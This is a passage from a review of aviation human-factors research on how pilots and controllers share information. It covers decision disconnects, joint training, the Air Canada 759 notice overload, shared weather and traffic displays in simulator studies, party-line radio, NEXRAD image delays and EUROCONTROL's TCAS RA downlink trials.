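Firefighters showed the opposite pattern. In *Breakdowns in coordinated decision making at and above the incident management team* (2015), Bearman, Grunwald and colleagues applied the same three categories to official inquiries into three large Australian wildfires and identified 44 breakdowns containing 83 disconnects. The fire teams nearly always resolved the evaluative disconnects but rarely resolved the operational and informational ones effectively. In one case, staff at a regional headquarters spent an afternoon struggling to find out how big the fire was. An earlier analysis of two of the fires, Bushfire CRC's *Breakdowns in Coordinated Decision Making in Teams Fighting Large-Scale Australian Bushfires*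 (2012), found that one unresolved disconnect often led to another.

Differences between the sources may explain part of the contrast. An inquiry collects evidence from everyone, so it can reveal gaps that nobody noticed during the fire. An ASRS reporter can describe only a gap that somebody eventually discovered, and discovering a missing fact often solves the problem. But this does not explain the Apollo 13 result, which came from transcripts of what people said at the time. Authority and time may also matter. An incident controller is in overall charge of a fire and can settle an argument, often over hours. A captain and an air traffic controller have authority over different things and may have only seconds. These explanations are untested. For now, the finding that evaluative disconnects are difficult applies to crews talking to people on the ground, and it may not hold for teams in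 general.

Software that detected disconnects as people talked might warn them early. Oard and colleagues made a first attempt at detecting them in the Apollo 13 recordings. They searched automatic transcripts mainly for the phrases "don't want to" and "don't do that", and a listener judged that 56 of 306 passages contained an operational disconnect. A simple classifier trained on some of these passages reached an accuracy of 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak for a control room, although the classifier used only the words of a single utterance, without tone of voice or the surrounding conversation.

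### Does more information cause more disagreement?

Aviation has been giving pilots more information and more responsibility. Bearman and colleagues suggest that more evaluative disconnects may be a "hidden cost" of this trend. This is plausible because a crew that can see a gap in the traffic is more likely to argue for using it. But neither of their studies compared crews who had more information with crews who had less, so the suggestion remains a hypothesis.

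It also leaves open whether the harm would outweigh the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that people fail to resolve one in ten informational disconnects and half of all evaluative ones. A new display that prevents ten informational disconnects would then prevent one unresolved problem, but it would lose that gain if it created two evaluative disconnects. The result depends on how many evaluative disconnects the display creates for each informational one it prevents, which nobody has measured in daily operations.

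The consequences also differ. An argument about a shortcut usually takes time and tries people's patience, while a crew unaware of another aircraft can die in a collision. The hidden drawback therefore matters more for information that invites negotiation, such as routes and landing order, than for a warning of converging traffic. The re-route experiment in the next section is closer to a direct test.

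### An expert panel on shared technology

Bearman, Miller and Orasanu (2011) used the same three categories in *Pilot/Controller Coordinated Decision Making in the Next Generation Air Transportation System*, a study of equipment that the United States was planning under NextGen, its programme to modernise air traffic control. They asked a panel of four human-factors experts, with between 6 and 26 years of experience, to look for ways new technology might make disconnects more or less likely. The panel held five meetings of about an hour each, discussing one technology per meeting after a technical expert had explained it. The five technologies were ADS-B, data link, a network for sharing flight and airspace data, a common weather service and a new voice switching system.

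The panel concluded that pilots and controllers may not see the same information even when they use the same source. A crew might open a weather map before a long briefing, while the controller sees the update ten minutes later. One might display storm tops and the other rainfall. Each could then refer to "the weather" and assume that the other had the same picture. This failure of common ground is harder to suspect because the source is shared. The panel added that having the same information would not necessarily improve joint decisions.

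Its other concerns were about trust. People might treat a common source as definitive, even when somebody has better information from looking out of the window. They might also trust automation so much that they fail to start a breakdown in coordination when they should. For example, a driver who stops at red runway lights and queries the controller's clearance is rightly interrupting a smoothly coordinated operation. Bearman, Miller and Orasanu recommended that pilots and controllers be able to find out the basis for a decision. They also suggested treating a new system as a new team member, which has to communicate well and make clear how it is functioning.

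Miller et al. (2011) combined the focus groups with interviews of 15 air traffic controllers. They expected the new ways of getting information to "alter rather than reduce" breakdowns. The interviews also suggested that some important non-operational information would disappear. A pilot's tone of voice may be an example.

A panel of four experts can think of problems that a designer has missed, and this one met early enough for designers to still make changes. But it was judging descriptions of equipment, most of which was not yet in use. Its members also heard one another's views, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate opinions would be. The panel could warn that a shared weather map might mislead people, but it could not estimate how often that would happen or how many misunderstandings the map would prevent.

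### What each profession gets wrong about the other

Some evaluative disconnects begin long before a flight, because pilots and controllers know too little about each other's work. The Global Aviation Information Network (GAIN), an international safety group with members from industry and government, surveyed pilots and controllers for *The Other End of the Radio* (2004).

Controllers thought pilots underestimated how much they do between radio calls. One wrote that "a quiet radio doesn't necessarily indicate controller isn't busy." The controller may be phoning a colleague, because a climb or turn can take the aircraft into airspace someone else controls. Others said that pilots treat the sky as empty and expect approval for any request. One complaint, which bears directly on safety, was that pilots often believe a controller will steer them around bad weather without being asked. The captain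 of the Miami flight made a similar assumption.

Pilots thought controllers underestimated cockpit workload. They said they do not miss calls on purpose, and that two seconds may be too short a wait for a reply. They also wanted controllers to explain the reasons for instructions. They complained especially about late runway changes. A controller may offer one as a favour, to shorten the taxi to the terminal, but the crew then has to reprogram the flight computer, review a new chart and brief the approach again, with one pilot looking down at a busy moment.

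Speed instructions cause similar trouble. GAIN gives the example of a controller who tells a crew to keep at least 190 knots until five miles out, where an airliner on a normal three-degree descent is at about 1,600 feet. Most airlines require a stable approach, with the speed and descent under control, by 500 feet in clear weather. If the aircraft averages 165 knots between those two points, the crew has about 75 seconds to slow down and settle. Modern airliners do not easily descend and slow down at the same time. If the crew can't do it, they should go around (break off the landing and try again), and the controller then has to fit the aircraft back into the queue.

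GAIN published a selection of answers, so they do not show how common each view was. Most are also second-hand. A controller's claim that pilots think the sky is empty is evidence of how controllers see pilots, who may not think that at all. The most useful answers describe the respondent's own behaviour. Some pilots admitted that they tried not to bother controllers with questions, or had been too embarrassed to say that they had not understood an instruction. The controllers who contributed to the report would much rather pilots asked a question than made a wrong turn.

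### Joint training and its measured effect

GAIN proposed that pilots and controllers learn about each other's work during initial training and throughout their careers. At the time, neither the FAA nor the European aviation authorities required pilots to take formal training in air traffic control. GAIN suggested that pilots study topics such as how controllers coordinate with each other and the limits of visual separation, and that controllers study topics such as cockpit workload, late runway changes and what crews do when TCAS issues an instruction. The methods ranged from informal telephone calls and regular meetings to linked simulators.

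Controllers and pilots had already trained together in several places. In the Netherlands, controllers flew emergencies in a Boeing 737 simulator, and 321 air traffic staff and 243 pilots attended joint discussions of a real incident. These discussions produced a short checklist for controllers handling an emergency, which includes keeping the frequency quiet and giving the crew time. In Frankfurt, engineers connected a radar simulator to up to eight flight simulators so that crews and controllers could practise the same emergency together. All the feedback on the Frankfurt programme was positive, but giving it was voluntary, and it doesn't show whether participants worked differently afterwards.

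Safety staff at US Airways noticed that an unusually high share of the airline's flights to runway 23 at Charlotte, North Carolina, were making steep or unstable approaches and going around. From late 1996, the airline's pilots and the airport's controllers taught each other about their jobs, and controllers tried the approaches in a flight simulator. According to GAIN's *Evaluating the Benefits of a Pilot/Controller Collaboration Initiative* (2004), go-arounds on runway 23 fell by 21% while air traffic rose by 10%. If traffic on that runway grew at the same rate, go-arounds per flight fell by about 28% (1 − 0.79 ÷ 1.10).

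GAIN estimated that this avoided 159 go-arounds a year, saving about $70,000 in operating costs and $72,000 in delays to other aircraft. It called its figures rough because one analyst had used simple models and a small sample of traffic. The estimated effect on collision risk was tiny, since the model predicted only one collision in 100 million go-arounds.

The training probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. GAIN compared Charlotte with its own past, not with a similar airport that had no training. The airline had chosen runway 23 because its figures were unusually bad, and such figures often improve on their own. The project also contributed to a change in the runway's instrument landing system, which could have made approaches easier regardless of what the controllers had learned. A go-around is often the right decision, so having fewer of them is an improvement only if unstable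 approaches fell too.

GAIN cites a laboratory study in which the same controller read the same complex clearances at two speeds. At 156 words a minute, 5% of the clearances led to an incorrect readback or a request to repeat, compared with 12% at 210 words a minute. A controller can apply this result by speaking more slowly, without knowing anything about cockpits.

### Air Canada 759: a fact among too many others

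On the night of 7 July 2017, Air Canada Flight 759 had clearance to land on runway 28R at San Francisco. The crew instead lined up with a parallel taxiway, where four airliners were waiting to depart, and flew low over the first of them before climbing away. The other parallel runway, 28L, was closed and dark. Pilots who expected to see two lit runways could easily mistake 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R.

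The crew had received notice of the closure but either overlooked or misinterpreted it. Sanders (2026), in *Prioritizing Safety-Critical Information in the National Airspace System*, a report for the FAA, recounts the NTSB's finding that the notice was buried among many less important ones.

Overload of this kind produces information inequality even though nobody has withheld anything. The tower knew that 28L was closed. The pilots had the closure in their papers, but apparently not in mind when they needed it, so in practice they were missing a fact that the sender had good reason to think they had. Although the information was available to both sides, this was not an evaluative disconnect, because the crew did not weigh up the closure and reach a different judgement.

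Every extra notice also makes the others harder to find. A crew with five minutes to review 100 notices has an average of three seconds for each. An authority that publishes everything can show that it told the pilots, but the pilots must then sort the notices themselves, often hours before they reach the place where a notice applies. Sanders lists runway closures and hazardous weather among the facts that crews have missed, misunderstood or received too late in other incidents.

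After the San Francisco incident, the NTSB recommended that the FAA improve how it presents safety-critical information to pilots. Sanders's report, published in March 2026, responds with a research plan in four phases:

1. Experts rate types of information for qualities such as importance, clarity and urgency, and researchers interview them about how they use it.
2. Controllers and other staff work through simulated scenarios with different levels of traffic and complexity, while researchers measure their performance, workload, situation awareness and trust.
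3. Researchers use the results to build and test a tool that helps decide what to present first, when and in what form.
4. The FAA plans how to introduce it.

The plan uses a "bow-tie" diagram, a standard tool in risk analysis. An unwanted event is in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right to limit the damage. Sanders treats overload and poor situation awareness as threats that weaken the preventive barriers, and asks how the volume, relevance, timing and format of information contribute to both.

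The report contains no results, so it can't yet show that any way of ranking notices works better than the current one. It also concentrates on controllers, although the people who missed the notice at San Francisco were pilots. Sanders attributes this focus to funding, access and research design, and recommends including pilots when the work is carried out. Pilots' needs may well differ. The closure of 28L was vital to a crew about to land beside it but irrelevant to one flying over California at 35,000 feet, so a single ranking of notices by importance would not suit both.

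## Simulator experiments on sharing and delaying information

In a simulator, researchers can run nearly the same traffic twice and change only what each person sees. This lets them test what the same crew and controller would do with better information, which incident reports cannot show. A group at MIT did this in the late 1990s to find out whether pilots and controllers who share information cooperate more or argue more.

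The researchers had some reason to expect pilots and controllers to argue when both had the same information. Pilots usually knew more about the weather and controllers more about the traffic, and each tended to defer to the other's better knowledge. Farley (1999), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Shared Information on Pilot/Controller Re-Route*, reasoned that sharing information could upset this unwritten arrangement and leave it unclear who should decide.

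### Storms and traffic on both screens

Six pilots took part, four from major airlines and two from corporate aviation, each paired with an experienced en route controller. The pilot flew one aircraft in a cockpit simulator, and an assistant flew all the other aircraft from a computer. The controller handled a small, busy sector over Indiana with five to eleven aircraft at a time.

Without sharing, only the pilot had a weather radar image and only the controller could see the traffic. With sharing, the storms also appeared on the controller's screen, and the pilot's map showed other aircraft within 100 nautical miles and 2,600 feet of altitude. Both knew before each run whether information would be shared. Each pair worked through three scenarios of about ten minutes with sharing and three equivalent ones without, for a total of 36 runs. Farley changed the call signs and mirrored the traffic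 pattern so that nobody would recognise a repeat.

The scenarios gave the pilot and the controller different obvious solutions. In one, a line of storms had two gaps. The pilot's shortest detour led through a gap that three other aircraft were also heading for, while the controller would have found it easier to route the pilot through the farther gap, behind two aircraft already going that way. In another, a short cut would have solved the controller's traffic conflict but taken the pilot into a storm. Every run included a storm and a converging aircraft that anyone who knew about them would have to act on, so Farley could judge from people's actions whether they were aware of them.

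| Result | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Controller showed awareness of the storm | 50% of runs | 94% of runs |
| Pilot showed awareness of the converging aircraft | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Losses of separation | 5 | 0 |

The 0% figure makes the pilots look worse than they were. Controllers often dealt with the converging aircraft before the pilot could react, and Farley counted those cases as ambiguous. Without sharing, the pilots also had no traffic display, which a cockpit with TCAS would provide.

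The storm drawings that Hansman described came from this experiment, and Farley's count shows they were less accurate than Hansman's summary suggests. Farley divided the sector's airways into short segments and checked each drawing against the real weather. Storms blocked 135 segments across the 18 drawings, and the controllers marked only 62 of them. They also marked 46 of the 333 clear segments as blocked. Some drew a storm where an aircraft had just flown straight through. They seem to have remembered the aircraft that asked for a detour better than those that passed without asking. In their normal work, they would have had basic weather symbols on the screen, and some would have marked the storms on the glass with a grease pencil.

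### The five losses of separation

In the two most serious cases, several crews asked at short notice to fly through the same gap in the weather, which the controller could not see. In one case, two airliners at the same altitude passed within 100 feet of each other in opposite directions, and in the other, two aircraft came within half a mile. Both times, the controller recognised the conflict only after the aircraft had passed. A weather display could well have prevented both conflicts, because the controller would have known in advance where the crews would want to fly.

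The remaining three were borderline, and their connection with shared information is weaker. In one, the controller was late to notice an aircraft arriving from the next sector. In another, the pilot selected the wrong autopilot mode. In the third, the controller told an aircraft to turn left, but the assistant flying the background traffic turned it right. Hansman later suggested that the weather display would have helped by reducing the controllers' workload, but questionnaires completed after each run showed no consistent difference in workload.

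If sharing had no effect, each loss would be equally likely with or without it. The chance of all five occurring in the unshared runs would then be about 3% (0.5⁵), but the chance of both serious ones occurring there would be 25%. The case for shared weather therefore depends more on the controllers' much better awareness of storms, and on how the two near-collisions developed, than on the count of five losses to none.

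### Cooperation, and who got to decide

With shared displays, controllers volunteered significantly more weather advice. Pilots and controllers also suggested more routes to each other, although the evidence for this increase was weaker (p < 0.09). In one run, a pilot asked for a 40-mile detour. The controller could see a closer gap and suggested a ten-degree right turn, then a direct route to Indianapolis. This saved the flight about four minutes, but the controller had the extra work of fitting it in with merging traffic.

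Arguments were rare. The number of exchanges about new routes hardly changed, with 37 in one condition and 38 in the other. In *The Effect of Shared Information on Pilot/Controller Situation Awareness and Re-Route Negotiation*, Farley, Hansman and colleagues (1998) had reported a rise from 28 to 34 after only five pairs, which suggested more negotiation. The rise disappeared when one more pair was added, which shows how fragile the smaller results are.

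Sharing did change who made the decision. Controllers who could not see the weather mostly granted whatever detour the pilot requested, so the pilot in effect chose the route. Controllers who could see it often told pilots to turn before they asked. One did this deliberately, thinking pilots would be more likely to accept an early instruction. The pilots accepted every such instruction, even when they had asked for a different route in the matching run without sharing. Some of the agreement therefore came from controllers choosing the route before any discussion.

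All six controllers rated the shared information "very valuable", and all the pilots rated it favourably. But the controllers disagreed about letting pilots see the traffic. Some thought it would help when lining up aircraft near an airport, while others feared that pilots would be less willing to accept their instructions. Farley saw exchanges that supported both views.

These results count somewhat against the suggestion by Bearman and colleagues that better-informed pilots and controllers will disagree more. But the experiment switched both displays on together, so the controllers' view of the weather may have prevented more arguments than the pilots' view of the traffic caused. The participants were also unpaid volunteers who had got to know each other during the day, and Farley warned that this friendliness was not typical of everyday work.

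### What crews overhear, and what they miss

If data link replaced radio calls, crews would lose much of the party line, the information they get by overhearing calls to and from other aircraft. Even crews without data link would be affected, because they would no longer overhear the crews that had it. *Identification of Important "Party Line" Informational Elements and the Implications for Situational* (Midkiff and Hansman, 1992) reports an analysis of radio calls around Chicago, in which about 90% of the calls involving arriving aircraft contained something potentially useful to other crews. Only a small fraction of this information would matter to any particular crew.

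They then asked 1,500 American Airlines pilots based in Chicago to rate what they overheard, and 184 replied. The reports the pilots rated most important were of windshear (a sudden change of wind) on final approach, an aircraft still on the runway where they were about to land, and an aircraft crossing the runway ahead of their takeoff. They rated catching controllers' mistakes 3.9 out of 5 for importance, but gave the party line only 3.1 for reliability in catching them. A runway accident at Los Angeles around the time of the survey may have raised some of these ratings.

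*'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* (Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff, 1995) reports a later survey that also covered commuter, private and military pilots. Pilots generally valued the party line most near the airport. They called over 40% of the listed items critical during approach, compared with under 30% in cruise. Private pilots, however, valued it about equally throughout a flight.

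Midkiff and Hansman tested whether crews use the information they say they value by putting seven airline crews in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. They scripted nine events into the background radio traffic of three flights between Los Angeles, San Francisco and Sacramento. Observers judged from recordings whether each crew had noticed each event and whether it had acted on it. Because of technical and scripting problems, some events covered only six crews.

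| What the crew could overhear | Not aware | Aware, took no action | Took action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windshear reports from aircraft ahead on final approach | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Very long delays for other aircraft in the same holding pattern | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Turbulence ahead | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| An aircraft failing to acknowledge an order to stop at a taxiway junction | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| An aircraft slow to leave the landing runway | 0 | 7 | 0 |
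| A crew on a crossing path that cannot see them | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| The controller turning the aircraft behind them but forgetting theirs | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A light aircraft heading into their holding pattern | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| An aircraft cleared to cross the runway during their takeoff | 6 | 0 | 0 |

None of the six crews noticed the controller clear another aircraft across their runway, although pilots in the survey had ranked this third in importance. The crews waiting for a turn towards the airport mostly knew they were in a line of arrivals, but none questioned the controller when the turn did not come. All seven crews that heard about an aircraft stuck on the runway discussed breaking off the landing, then waited for the tower to tell them to.

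Crews mostly acted on what they overheard about weather and delays, when they had time to think and could respond without asking the controller first. Acting on an overheard traffic conflict could mean telling a controller they had made a mistake. Hansman and colleagues suggest that crews were reluctant to do this based only on what they heard on the radio, especially because the simulator had no TCAS to confirm it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this reluctance from that of time pressure, because the busiest moments also involved traffic.

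Six crews on takeoff are a small sample, but they failed to notice the crossing. This suggests that being able to hear the fire truck's clearance in the cockpit did little to protect the jet's pilots at LaGuardia.

Listening to other aircraft's radio calls also has drawbacks. In *The effects of party line communication on flight task performance*, Hodgetts, Farmer and colleagues (2005) had four Dutch crews make six landings each in a Boeing 747 simulator, half with normal background radio and half with only the calls they needed. With the background radio, pilots reported more workload, frustration and distraction. They also took longer over the descent checklist, which involved some discussion, and their touchdown points varied more along the runway.

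The landing result is odd, since the background radio was almost silent during final approach. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that the effort of listening may have accumulated over the flight. Other measures, such as how steadily the pilots held the aircraft's pitch and bank, showed no difference. The experiment measured only the party line's drawbacks for the crews and did not test whether they learned anything useful from it. Together, this experiment and the NASA results suggest that the party line is most useful in quiet periods, whereas pilots value it most near the airport, where they are busiest.

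### Replacing the party line

A traffic display could replace some of the information crews overhear on the radio. When Midkiff and Hansman asked pilots trained on TCAS whether its display could do this, 44 were favourable, 45 neutral and 24 unfavourable. One pilot already used it to work out the landing order. Another said it showed too many aircraft near the airport and distracted the crew from looking out of the window.

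Engineers had also tried sending data-link messages to every aircraft within a certain distance, to recreate the party line as text. This increased workload, because crews had to look down and read messages to find out whether they were relevant. Pilots listening to the radio can do much of that filtering while looking outside.

Hansman and colleagues preferred to select the important facts, show them graphically and store them until the crew had time to look. Midkiff and Hansman also advised against starting data link on tower and approach frequencies, where crews value the party line most and have the least time to read. Pilots in their survey wanted about an equal mix of voice and data link, averaging 3.03 on a scale from 1 (data link only) to 5 (voice only). When they were told that the critical party-line information would be replaced, the average moved slightly towards data link, to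 2.71.

A display can also show what another aircraft is about to do, which crews rarely overhear in time. Hansman describes an experiment in which airline pilots avoided conflicts using a basic TCAS display or one of three more informative ones. They began their manoeuvres earlier with a display that added the other aircraft's selected altitude and heading than with the basic one. They also began earlier with a simpler display that showed how fast the aircraft was approaching, a side view and a conflict prediction. So part of the benefit may have come from a clearer picture of the conflict rather than from knowing the other pilot's intentions.

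Inside the cockpit, text creates a smaller version of the same problem. Both pilots normally hear a spoken clearance, but one can read a text without the other knowing what it says. Baker, DiMare and Boehm-Davis (2013), in *Data Communications Human Factors Task 2*, compared three ways of handling this with 18 pairs of airline pilots on a desktop simulator:

- The pilot who was not flying read the message aloud, and the other only listened.
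- The pilot who was not flying read it aloud, and the other then read it silently.
- Both read it silently, one after the other.

When one pilot read the message aloud and the other only listened, workload was significantly lower on one measure and replies were fastest, though the difference in speed could have been chance. But with this method nobody would catch a misreading. Pilots strongly preferred to hear the message and then check it for themselves. Baker and colleagues recommended that both pilots read it silently and one then read it aloud for the other to confirm. This is a sensible precaution against a shared mistake, but they had not tested it, and it probably takes longer than any of the three methods they tested.

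### Weather images of different ages

A cockpit display can make old information look new. Many pilots receive images by data link from NEXRAD, the US network of ground weather radars. A provider combines scans from several radars into one mosaic image, and the display shows the mosaic's age. Wood (2012) reported an NTSB warning that the display counts this age from when the provider made the mosaic, not from when the radars scanned the weather. The weather data could be up to 20 minutes older than the display indicated.

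A new mosaic can also include old scans, because the provider does not always have fresh data from every radar. Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* points out that a service that updates every five minutes could therefore show weather 25 minutes old. A storm moving at 40 knots travels about 17 nautical miles in that time. A pilot who allowed for a displayed age of five minutes would adjust the storm's estimated position by only about three miles, leaving an error of more than 13.

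Smaller delays can matter too. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes an accident cited in the NTSB's warning in which the displayed conditions were six to eight minutes old. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* reports 13 related accidents in the NTSB's database. That count does not show how often the delay was to blame, or how many other pilots stayed out of storms because they had the images.

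In a simulator experiment, 15 two-pilot crews had both onboard weather radar and NEXRAD images. The crews were cautious and often flew around weather they could have flown through. When the two sources disagreed, they trusted the onboard radar more but still used the NEXRAD image to supplement it. This is reasonable, since onboard radar is current but nearby storms can hide others behind them.

Showing the age of a weather image helps people tell an old image from a new one, at least in the laboratory. In one experiment, 21 people compared two images and decided which was more recent. They were fastest and most accurate when the label stated the age directly, and did worse when it gave a clock time or Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard time in aviation. But they did not have to work out where the storm had gone, which a pilot does by multiplying the delay by the storm's speed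 and then allowing for the aircraft's own movement. Hua, Ling and Thomas (2015), in *Effects of Delayed Radar Information on Distance Estimation*, designed an experiment closer to this problem, varying both the delay and the storms' speed. They note that the images can be over 14 minutes old on arrival and that pilots may not fully realise this.

Changing the label's format cannot correct a wrong age. The display would need to show the time of the oldest scan in the mosaic, or the age of the weather at each point. The FAA and other researchers have considered letting pilots move a cursor over the image to see the age at any spot. That would be more accurate, but a pilot would have to suspect a problem before checking.

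### Delays in conversation

Voice can also arrive late, particularly when the pilot is on the ground. A controller's call to a remotely piloted aircraft may go by radio to the aircraft and then by satellite to the pilot. If the satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, the signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel up and back down. The reply takes just as long to return, so the controller waits nearly half a second longer for it to begin, plus any delay in the equipment.

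That is over a quarter of the average silence that Prinzo and McClellan measured between calls. Another crew could mistake the longer pause for a free frequency and block the reply with its own call. The remote pilot could also wrongly think the frequency was free, because it would still sound quiet for a quarter of a second after somebody else had begun to speak. The extra waiting would use little radio time if few aircraft were remotely piloted, but a single blocked call can matter a great deal.

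How well people adapt to such delays is harder to calculate. Krausman (2019) tested teams that communicated with delays over audio alone or audio and video. The delays did not have the expected effects on teams whose members already knew each other. This finding offers only limited reassurance about pilots and controllers, because they seldom know each other.

Baker and colleagues cite several studies in which exchanges took longer by data link text than by voice. One of these also found fewer errors with text, and in others crews often reread a message instead of having to ask the controller to repeat it. The greater accuracy is worth the extra time when a crew is receiving a long route change.

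### Cause, rarity and habit

A simulator's main advantage is that it can isolate a cause. Farley's controllers worked both with and without storms on their screens, so they saw storms better because of the display, not because of a difference in skill between groups. In a simulator, researchers also know exactly what a crew could have heard, even if the crew never noticed it.

Rare events are much harder to study this way. Farley's 18 runs with sharing amounted to about three hours of traffic. Even if each run with sharing had a one-in-ten chance of a loss of separation, there would still have been a 15% chance of seeing no losses in all 18. The result cannot show that shared information makes a sector safe enough for real air traffic control, where a one-in-ten risk every ten minutes would be intolerable.

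Because unusual events are rare, experimenters put them close together, as Midkiff and Hansman did with nine in three flights. Crews who notice this may listen more carefully than they would on a normal flight. But the NASA crews had only half a day to learn an unfamiliar cockpit, so they may have missed more. The results don't show which effect was larger. Volunteers also know they are being watched and nobody will be hurt, so they may be more patient with each other and quicker to try an untested suggestion.

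The experiments' largest omission is probably the habits people form over time. Farley's pairs met for about four hours, which is long enough to learn a display but too short to show how people would use it after several years. Pilots might start arguing over gaps in the traffic, or controllers might stop asking for weather reports because they have a picture of the weather. A pilot and a controller who had met that morning had no reason to develop a habit like the quick "traffic in sight" reports around Washington.

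## Simulator experiments on what automation should reveal

Farley's experiment was about facts in the outside world, such as storms and other aircraft. People who work with automation may also need to know about the automation itself, such as what instructions it has given someone else or what it left out of its advice. RA downlink is the simplest case, because it only passes on to controllers an instruction that TCAS has already given to a crew. It looked like an obvious improvement after Überlingen, and EUROCONTROL began studying it in 2003, but air traffic organisations have not agreed on whether controllers should see it.

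### RA downlink in the simulator

In the first experiment, reported in *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (Dehn, 2009), 30 controllers from ten European centres watched recorded traffic on one display without RAs and three that showed them in different ways. With RAs displayed, the controllers knew better which ones TCAS had issued, but they understood the geometry of the conflict and its later development no better than without them. Most expected the display to reduce contradictory instructions, but the experiment could not test this because controllers could not give instructions to recorded traffic.

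In late 2005, EUROCONTROL let controllers handle the traffic themselves. Its *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) covers 48 runs by 12 controllers working in pairs, with RA downlink in half the runs. The simulated pilots reported their RAs promptly in some runs and late in others. In 25 runs, the RA occurred because an aircraft was climbing or descending fast towards a level next to another aircraft's. In the other 23, a pilot or controller had made a mistake.

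| Measure | Effect of RA downlink |
|---|---|
| Instructions that contradicted an RA | Two without it, none with it |
| Losses of separation after the RA | No difference |
| Memory of the encounter, after a mistake | Better with it |
| Memory of the encounter, after a fast climb or descent | No difference |
| Controllers' ratings of their own workload | No difference |

The two contradictory instructions are weak evidence, because both would fall in the runs without the display a quarter of the time by chance alone. In one case, the controller gave the instruction even though the pilot had already told them about the RA. A symbol that stays beside the aircraft might have been a better reminder than a spoken report, but two cases are too few to show this.

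The memory result is stronger. Controllers had to recall details such as the direction of the resolution advisory (RA) and whether it had led to another conflict. After encounters caused by a mistake, they scored significantly higher with the display (p = 0.02). Controllers also most need help in these encounters, since their workload was higher and their awareness lower than when an aircraft had approached its level too fast.

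Researchers had worried that an RA on the screen would draw controllers' attention away from other aircraft. To test this, they had simulated pilots make unrelated requests after each encounter. Controllers answered 67 of the 80 recorded requests correctly and promptly, so the test was probably too easy to reveal a difference. The researchers also counted aircraft that controllers handed over late to the next sector. After a mistake, this number was somewhat higher with RA downlink, though the difference could have been due to chance.

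EUROCONTROL's reports differ on whether attention narrowed, and the data are too limited to settle the question. The experimental report found no evidence that it did. *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study)* (2007), which summarises the whole programme, says that the better understanding may have drawn attention away from less urgent traffic.

The controllers were split on whether the display helped them understand the situation. After each run with it, they were asked to rate this, and they gave 22 favourable ratings, 19 unfavourable and six in the middle. Seven of the 12 said the RA information had confused them at least once. Two disliked the symbol for "adjust vertical speed", a horizontal bar that looked to them like level flight.

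The controllers thought the display would help them give crews information about nearby traffic, but they gave less of it when they had the display. EUROCONTROL suggests this may be no loss, because a crew following an RA is busy and the information can be wrong. At Überlingen, for example, the controller wrongly reported traffic at "2 o'clock".

### How quickly the controller finds out

The benefit of RA downlink depends on how much sooner it reaches the controller than the pilot's call does. A mathematical model made for EUROCONTROL in 2005 combined equipment delays with the time people take to notice and understand a message. It estimated that an en route controller takes 30 seconds on average to learn of an RA from the pilot. With a downlink through ordinary radar, the controller would know within 9 seconds in 95% of cases. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute gains 750 feet in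 30 seconds and 225 feet in 9.

TCAS issues an RA only 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, so an average spoken report may arrive when the encounter is nearly over. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025), an article in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, cites 2009 research in which pilots reported only 48% of RAs to climb or descend. Half of those reports seem to have come within 16 seconds. When one crew says nothing, the other crew has often reported the encounter, so the missing reports are not all separate failures.

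Most of the remaining delay comes from the rotating antenna, which has to point at the aircraft to collect the message. The wait averages half a rotation, or two to five seconds. Fixed receivers that pick up signals from all directions avoid it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's air traffic research programme, reports that a test system delivered valid RAs within two seconds and filtered out false ones during more than three years of monitoring.

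Filtering matters because the raw data are poor. EUROCONTROL specialists interviewed for *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017), a study by Belgium's air traffic organisation, Belgocontrol, said that faulty equipment on some aircraft sends empty RA messages, which can make up to 95% of the total. Software can easily recognise these.

### Is the crew following it?

A downlinked RA shows the controller what TCAS has instructed, but not whether the crew is complying. If the crew makes no radio call, a new instruction from the controller could be dangerous, because the crew may be following the RA. But if the crew is ignoring it, the controller may still be responsible for separation and could be wrong to stay silent.

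At Überlingen, a downlink would have shown "climb" beside an aircraft that was descending on the controller's instruction. The controller would probably not have repeated the instruction, but would still have had to work out what to do next.

The international federation of controllers' associations, IFATCA, opposes RA downlink largely for this reason. It argues that a pilot's call confirms that there is an RA, that the crew is following it, and that the aircraft is leaving its clearance, while the automatic message confirms none of these. The message does confirm that there is an RA if the system filters out false messages, but IFATCA is right about the other two points. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, supported the display at a 2009 workshop because it could shorten the time during which controllers are unaware of an RA.

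The 12 controllers in EUROCONTROL's experiment did not agree on when their responsibility should end. Three of the six pairs wanted it to depend on the pilot's report alone. Two preferred whichever came first, the report or the downlink, and the last pair thought the downlink was enough. One pair also said that controllers would need special training because they normally act on a warning, but would have to hold back on this one.

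Changing the aircraft could remove some of the uncertainty. Airbus has equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the RA automatically, partly out of concern that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly. If most aircraft did this, a controller who saw an RA could be more confident about what would happen next. Another Airbus function slows a climb or descent towards the selected level when TCAS has detected traffic nearby, which prevents many of the RAs that controllers regard as a nuisance.

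### Where controllers have used it

Several countries introduced RA downlink before any international procedure for it existed. EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Resolution Advisory (RA) Downlink Workshop Report* (2009) and the Belgocontrol study describe what those countries did.

| Country | Decision | Experience or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | In use from 2003 | Slow updates and too many unneeded alerts; supervisors could switch it off, and Tokyo later disabled it |
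| Czech Republic | Trial from May 2009, then use "for information only" | About one RA a day; no complaints from controllers in the first months |
| Hungary | For information only | Controllers usually wait for the pilot to confirm; few comments |
| United Kingdom | Regulator does not allow it | Many RAs need no report, false messages are possible, and no procedures exist |
| United States | Decided against it | Many RAs need no change of path, and crews who disregard one could cause confusion |

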